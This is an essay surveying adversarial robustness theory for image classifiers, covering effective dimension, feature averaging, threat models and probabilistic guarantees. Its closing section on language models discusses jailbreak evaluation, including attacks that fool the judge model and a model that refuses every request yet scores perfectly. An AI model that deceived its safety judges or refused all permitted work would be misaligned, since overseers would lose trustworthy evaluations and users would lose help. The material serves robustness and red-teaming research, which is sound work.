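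The correlation is striking, but the sampling method could produce much of it. The search starts from random noise, which varies in every direction. If a network is fragile, a tiny step turns the noise into a confident "cat", so the search stops almost where it began and the samples keep the full dimension of the noise. With a robust network, the search has to travel farther. High dimension would then result from fragility rather than cause it. The 0.9 confidence threshold adds to the problem, because it is below the usual confidence of ordinary networks on test images and well above the 60% to 70% typical of robust ones.

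Dimension in the strict sense can't explain the difference between networks either. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so every image above the threshold has a small ball of such images around it, and the set has all 3,072 dimensions for fragile and robust networks alike. A tiny ball also has full dimension and is far from almost everything. Salvatore and colleagues derive a formula for the distance from a random point to a flat ellipsoid that reflects this. The average squared distance is about

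$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $d$ is the ellipsoid's dimension and $R$ its typical radius. Raising $d$ from near 0 to 3,060 reduces the first term from 512 to 2, but the second term is small only if the ellipsoid is also large.

A direct test would lower the dimension by other means, such as training a network to put noise in a separate "none of these" class. If the dimension fell but the network stayed just as fragile on photographs, a low dimension would not be enough for robustness. A robust network whose classes still had a participation ratio near 3,000 would show that a low dimension is not necessary.

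### When a robust network exists but training misses it

The three accounts so far describe trained networks, but leave open whether a robust alternative was available and training failed to find it, as happened with the sphere network that further training spoiled. In a simple example from Nakkiran, each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule tells black from white even if an adversary changes every pixel by up to 0.9 on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these images to 99.9% training accuracy failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01. It had still been robust after one pass through the data.

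Here the network becomes fragile by fitting wrong labels, as the law of robustness would suggest, and the fragility disappears without the label noise. But several theorems show that networks trained on correct labels can still be fragile.

They rely on a known fact about gradient descent. Many different networks fit the training data perfectly, and the training method favours some of them over others, a tendency known as its implicit bias. For certain networks, including two-layer ReLU networks, training with a standard loss and very small steps leads towards a solution of a particular problem: make the squared weights as small as possible while keeping every training example's score at least 1 on the correct side. (Strictly, it leads to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution.)

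In 2022, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that this bias can lead to fragile networks. They studied training inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another. A two-layer network can fit these inputs and withstand large changes to them, but every network that meets the first-order conditions is vulnerable to much smaller changes.

A simplified case shows the reason. It has $k$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions, all of length $\sqrt d$ and at right angles to one another, half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. One network has a separate hidden unit for each input, with a threshold that keeps the unit inactive unless the input is close to its own example. Another has only two hidden units, one responding to the sum of the positive examples and the other to the sum of the negative ones. Both networks give every positive example a score of exactly $+1$ and every negative example a score of exactly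 $-1$. The comparison below uses $k = 100$ and $d = 3{,}072$.

| | One unit per example | Two summing units |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the squared weights | about 200 | about 0.5 |
| Smallest change that flips a training example | at least $\sqrt d/2 \approx 28$ | $\sqrt{d/k} \approx 5.5$ |

The second network has far smaller weights, so it is much closer to the solutions training tends to produce. It is fragile because an adversary can subtract a little of every positive example from the input and add a little of every negative one. Each of these 100 changes is small, but the summing units add up their effects. The same combined change works on every positive example.

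Fitting a few isolated points does not show that a network will have low test error. Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro addressed this in 2023 by studying data that fall into clusters whose centres are only weakly correlated. They proved that training on such data leads to networks that generalise well, even with far more weights than the task needs. They also proved that these networks are vulnerable to small changes in the input, although robust networks that fit the data exist. The same bias of training can therefore account for both the low test error and the adversarial examples.

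Li and colleagues named the mechanism feature averaging in 2024. They analysed the training of two-layer networks on clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another, and proved that each hidden unit learns an average of several centres. Each centre is a robust feature, but their average is a non-robust one. The data contain both kinds of feature, so in this setting the training method determines which kind the network uses, and the dataset alone cannot explain the network's vulnerability.

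If feature averaging is the cause, finer labels should make a network more robust, because training it to identify the cluster, and not just one of two broad classes, removes the reason to merge the centres. Li and colleagues proved that training on such labels gives a robust network in their setting. Ordinary networks trained on ImageNet remain easy to fool, even though its 1,000 categories are already fairly narrow. This doesn't refute the theory, since a category may still contain many clusters, but labels would have to be much finer than ImageNet's to help.

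## What a theory of robustness would have to deliver

The robust error is one measure of how fragile a network is, and feature averaging is one proposed explanation for that fragility. A theory of robustness would have to both measure and explain fragility in the networks people use in practice. This amounts to seven requirements, some taken from the literature and the others inferred from the experiments and theorems on fragile networks.

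1. Name the changes the adversary may make and what counts as an error, including when a change alters the correct label (literature).
2. Measure where the errors lie, not only how many there are (inferred).
3. Give informative numbers for real networks (literature).
4. Rank networks correctly when the training settings change (literature on generalisation, extended here to robustness).
5. Be computable without relying on one attack (literature).
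6. Explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, and why chosen changes do so much more damage than random ones (inferred).
7. Explain why ordinary training produces fragile networks (inferred).

### The case for each requirement

A threat model normally includes assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without one, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. It is impossible to refute if the defender can dismiss any error by replying that this kind of attack was never meant to count, and trivially easy if every input counts, because one ordinary test error is then enough.

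The definition of an error matters just as much. The attack in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* changes the digit that an image shows, and it worked against both certified and adversarially trained MNIST defences. A certificate proves that the prediction stays the same, but a prediction that was right for the original image is wrong once the digit has changed.

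The need to locate errors follows from classifiers A and B on the unit interval, which had the same test error but very different distances to it. A robust error at a single $\epsilon$ has a milder form of the same problem. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, argues that one should study how the share of vulnerable inputs grows as the adversary's limit rises. When the limit rises from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon + t$, the newly vulnerable share in one region grows like

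$$t^{(m-d)/\beta},$$

where $m$ is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie and $d$ is the dimension of the set from which the vulnerable region spreads. The required change rises with distance from that set to the power $\beta$.

Suppose the data lie on a 20-dimensional surface. If vulnerability spreads from a 19-dimensional boundary and $\beta = 1$, doubling $t$ doubles the newly vulnerable share. If it spreads from a single point and $\beta = 2$, doubling $t$ multiplies that share by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. Two networks with the same robust error at $\epsilon$ can therefore respond very differently to a slightly stronger adversary. Huang describes the theory as structural rather than algorithmic, and it gives no method for finding these exponents in a trained network.

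A theory of robustness would have to deliver both informative numbers and correct rankings, and one does not guarantee the other. A bound above $10^9$ is uninformative because it is compatible with every possible robust error. A measure with sensible values can still be misleading if changing the learning rate reverses its trend, as happened with the path norm. Checking a ranking also requires a standard for comparison, and the obvious one, robust error, is known only within limits.

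Those limits are why a robustness test should not rely on one attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 published defences that later work showed to be weaker than reported. They recommend looking for "hardness inversion", where a defence appears to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result means the test was incomplete. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) likewise distinguishes between a network having no adversarial examples and a particular attack failing to find any.

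Computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard in general, so it is not a realistic demand. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical alternative, using attacks and certificates to bound the worst case from both sides. The gap between the two bounds is still large, and most certification methods are too slow for large datasets or add a lot of computation. A theory that narrowed the gap would be useful even without closing it.

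The facts that constrain explanations most are that adversarial examples transfer between networks and that random noise rarely causes errors. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) takes transfer across architectures and training sets as a sign that the vulnerability is systematic. But if errors filled much of the space around each image, random noise would often cause them. The errors therefore have to be close to typical images, rare among random changes, and largely in the same places for different networks.

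Huang describes transfer as the case in which a direction that moves an input closer to an error of one network also moves it closer to an error of another. This makes clear what has to happen, but not why two networks would share such directions.

To meet the last requirement, a theory has to account for the training method as well as the data. On the concentric spheres, and on the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, training can produce a fragile network even though a robust one exists.

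### How the existing measures compare

In the table, "disputed" means that the evidence conflicts or that researchers disagree about it.

| Requirement | Robust error | Lipschitz constant | Margin and gradient norm | Probabilistic robustness | Certified radius | Learned-feature measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names changes and errors | yes | partly | no | yes | disputed | partly |
| Locates errors | partly | partly | partly | no | partly | no |
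| Informative numbers | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Ranks networks correctly | partly | partly | disputed | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| Needs no particular attack | no | yes | partly | disputed | yes | no |
| Explains transfer and the weakness of noise | no | no | partly | no | no | disputed |
| Explains ordinary training | no | disputed | no | no | no | disputed |

A robustness certificate assumes that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the certified radius. This assumption is safe for imperceptible changes but not for changes as large as those commonly allowed on MNIST.

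In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the margin mostly reflected how well a network had fitted its attacked training images. The gradient norm is a poor guide to robustness, though it may be a fair guide to the robust generalisation gap.

Probabilistic robustness separates ordinary networks from adversarially trained ones, but it does badly at ranking the adversarially trained ones. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues report results for six versions of adversarial training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With uniform noise of up to 0.12, probabilistic robustness ranks 10 of the 15 pairs in the opposite order to accuracy under AutoAttack. All six probabilistic robustness values lie between 93% and 95%, so chance may explain some of the reversals. The results also depend on the noise distribution. The ordinary network withstands 47% of uniform changes at this limit but only 30% of changes drawn from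 a Laplace distribution.

Certified accuracy at fixed radii is harder to inflate than the average certified radius, but it still depends on how well the certification method suits the network. If two networks are equally robust, the one trained with certification in mind will usually receive larger certified radii and so rank higher.

Salvatore and colleagues found that the effective dimension of a class falls as robust accuracy rises on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If they used the same search method on both datasets, that method could still be producing the correlation.

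Probabilistic robustness can be measured by sampling noise, without an attack. *Get Global Guarantees* objects that finitely many samples cannot verify a common form of the measure, the probability that an input's own failure probability is below some tolerance. This is correct, but it only rules out certainty. Ordinary test error has the same limitation, and people accept a confidence interval for it. The measurement does depend on a search when researchers replace fixed noise with the most damaging distribution they can find.

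The fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran's reply to it are consistent if some attacks exploit patterns that different networks share and others exploit quirks of a single network. Nobody can yet use the data and the training method to predict how common each kind is.

For ordinary training, the law of robustness sets a minimum Lipschitz constant, but only for networks that fit noisy labels. That minimum may also be too small to matter for real images.

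**Learned-feature measures under ordinary training.** Feature averaging comes closest to a full explanation, but it is still unknown whether it happens in deep networks trained on photographs.

The measures that give usable numbers explain almost nothing about why networks are vulnerable, and the more explanatory accounts are hard to quantify. The gradient is a partial exception, since it helps to explain why adversarial perturbations do more damage than random ones, though not why they transfer between networks.

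### Which attackers to defend against

The mathematics does not determine the allowed changes. Most researchers choose a small norm ball around an image drawn at random, and in *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, Gilmer and colleagues ask who would attack a real system that way. They distinguish attackers by what they are free to submit:

- a version of a given input that people cannot tell from the original
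- any version of a given input that keeps its content
- any input that looks genuine
- any input that contains what the attacker needs, such as working malware
- any input at all

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture or add a border because viewers don't mind. A spammer writes a message from scratch and has no original to stay close to. Knocking over a stop sign is an easier way to make a self-driving car miss it than computing a subtle pattern to put on it.

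Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but is a large change in any of the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST defence by Madry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it within its own threat model. The defended model's accuracy fell to 0% when they changed only background pixels, without trying to hide the change. When they instead drew a line across the digit at a random angle, they needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

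They also describe an attacker who submits unmodified, ordinary inputs until the network misclassifies one. Defences that raise the test error make this attack easier. Based on the PRBench figures for CIFAR-10, the attacker needs about 19 tries on average against the ordinary network and about 6 against the adversarially trained one.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this in a separate passage of the paper. He argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared between models, and that the volume of inputs on which a classifier errs is mostly irrelevant. The inputs produced by a one-step gradient attack have zero volume, but for most undefended networks they very probably include an error. He would choose between networks by estimating how often an adversary will be present.

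Let $q$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker as strong as AutoAttack. The ordinary network's expected accuracy is $94.85(1-q)$ per cent, and the adversarially trained network's is $83.83(1-q) + 46.34q$. The second is higher once $q$ exceeds about 19%. The share of attacks would be far lower than that for a photo album, but may be higher for a filter that people are paid to evade. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are.

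Goodfellow's objection is persuasive about attackers with access to gradients, and it supports measuring where errors lie. But it doesn't show that the norm ball describes real attackers. Small norm-bounded changes are better studied as a scientific problem, because they reveal something odd about how networks generalise, regardless of who might exploit it.

### Every allowed change, or nearly every one

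Some AI safety researchers want worst-case guarantees because a powerful system could do irreversible damage before anyone had time to correct it. If one failure can outweigh all the successes, good average performance on the training distribution is not enough. These researchers mainly want a guarantee that a system will not competently pursue the wrong goal. They do not hope to eliminate every error, and a system may still perform badly when it meets a new situation.

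Training an adversary to search for catastrophic inputs and then correcting the failures it finds is the obvious method, but it removes only those failures. Suppose finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. The 20th then takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, but the 40th may still occur by accident in a widely used system.

Formal verification would cover every input at once, but it needs a precise definition of a catastrophe and takes a great deal of computation for large networks. Tools for inspecting a network's internal computations might help researchers decide where to search for dangerous conditions. A guarantee would require finding every way the network can fail, and even people who favour this research doubt that such tools would do that.

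In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) call adversarial training overly conservative and propose training networks to resist most changes to an input instead of all of them. They show that learning to resist every change can require arbitrarily many examples, but that, for some classes of problem, a learner that may fail on a tiny share of changes needs no more examples than ordinary learning and loses vanishingly little accuracy. Image classification may not be one of these favourable cases.

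The claimed reduction in computation is less certain. Robey and colleagues report that their method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench the same approach took 61 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 30 for PGD training, because it draws several random changes for every image. Different settings may explain the contradiction.

The acceptable failure probability depends on how often people use the system. If a billion uses should carry at most a 1% chance of any failure, each use can have a failure probability of at most about $10^{-11}$. By the rule of three, confirming this with random tests would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. That is impractical for most systems, so a probabilistic target also needs a theory of where failures occur.

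Tolerating rare failures is sensible for a camera that corrects a wrong label in the next frame, and worst-case training would reduce its accuracy unnecessarily. The argument for tolerance is weakest when a failure can't be undone or when someone is deliberately searching for one.

### Language models: no agreed distance and no simple test of harm

Schwinn and colleagues write the robustness problem in a general form:

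$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde x \in \mathcal C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big).$$

The set $\mathcal C(x)$ contains the allowed versions of the input $x$, and $d_{\text{out}}$ measures how much the output changes. For an image classifier, $\mathcal C(x)$ can be a norm ball, and $d_{\text{out}}$ can be 1 if the class changes and 0 otherwise. Researchers have not agreed on a choice of either for language models.

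Counting changed words is easy but has little to do with meaning. Adding "not" reverses a sentence, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point to a deeper difference between attacks on image classifiers and attacks on language models. The right label for an image depends on the image, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack, and the norm ball rules it out. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so researchers usually let the adversary write any prompt.

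This removes changes that alter the correct label, but it also removes $\epsilon$. Without a distance between prompts, there is no adversarial distance, certified radius or curve showing how vulnerability grows with the size of the change. Also, not every harmful output reveals a weakness. A user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

The output is no easier to judge. People disagree about what is harmful, and many answers fall somewhere between a refusal and real help, such as a willing but useless reply. Early studies searched the output for certain phrases, and later ones mostly use another language model as the judge. Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

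Rando and colleagues add that an attack can fool the judge as well as the model, so a successful attack would look like a failure. A defence could also run the same judge on its own outputs and block whatever the judge flags. It would get a perfect score but still let through any harmful outputs the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect score, so any definition of success has to include usefulness, which is again a matter of opinion.

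Failed attacks are weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image models. Text is made of discrete symbols, so gradients are a poor guide to better prompts, and both papers reported in 2025 that people still found stronger attacks by hand than automated methods did. A standard check on image evaluations is to let the attacker replace the whole image. This attack should always succeed, so if it fails, the test is faulty. The same check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks often failed even with no limit on the prompt, and we can't tell whether the test or the model was responsible.

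Schwinn and colleagues recommend narrower problems with measurable outcomes, such as testing one type of harm at a time on models that anyone can download. The token predictions that Wu and Hilton studied are an extreme example, since both the event and the distribution of inputs are exactly defined. Narrow problems make results comparable, but progress on one may not help with others. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm-bounded images as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to other problems. The best methods train directly on the chosen norm, and their robustness does not seem to carry over to other threat models.
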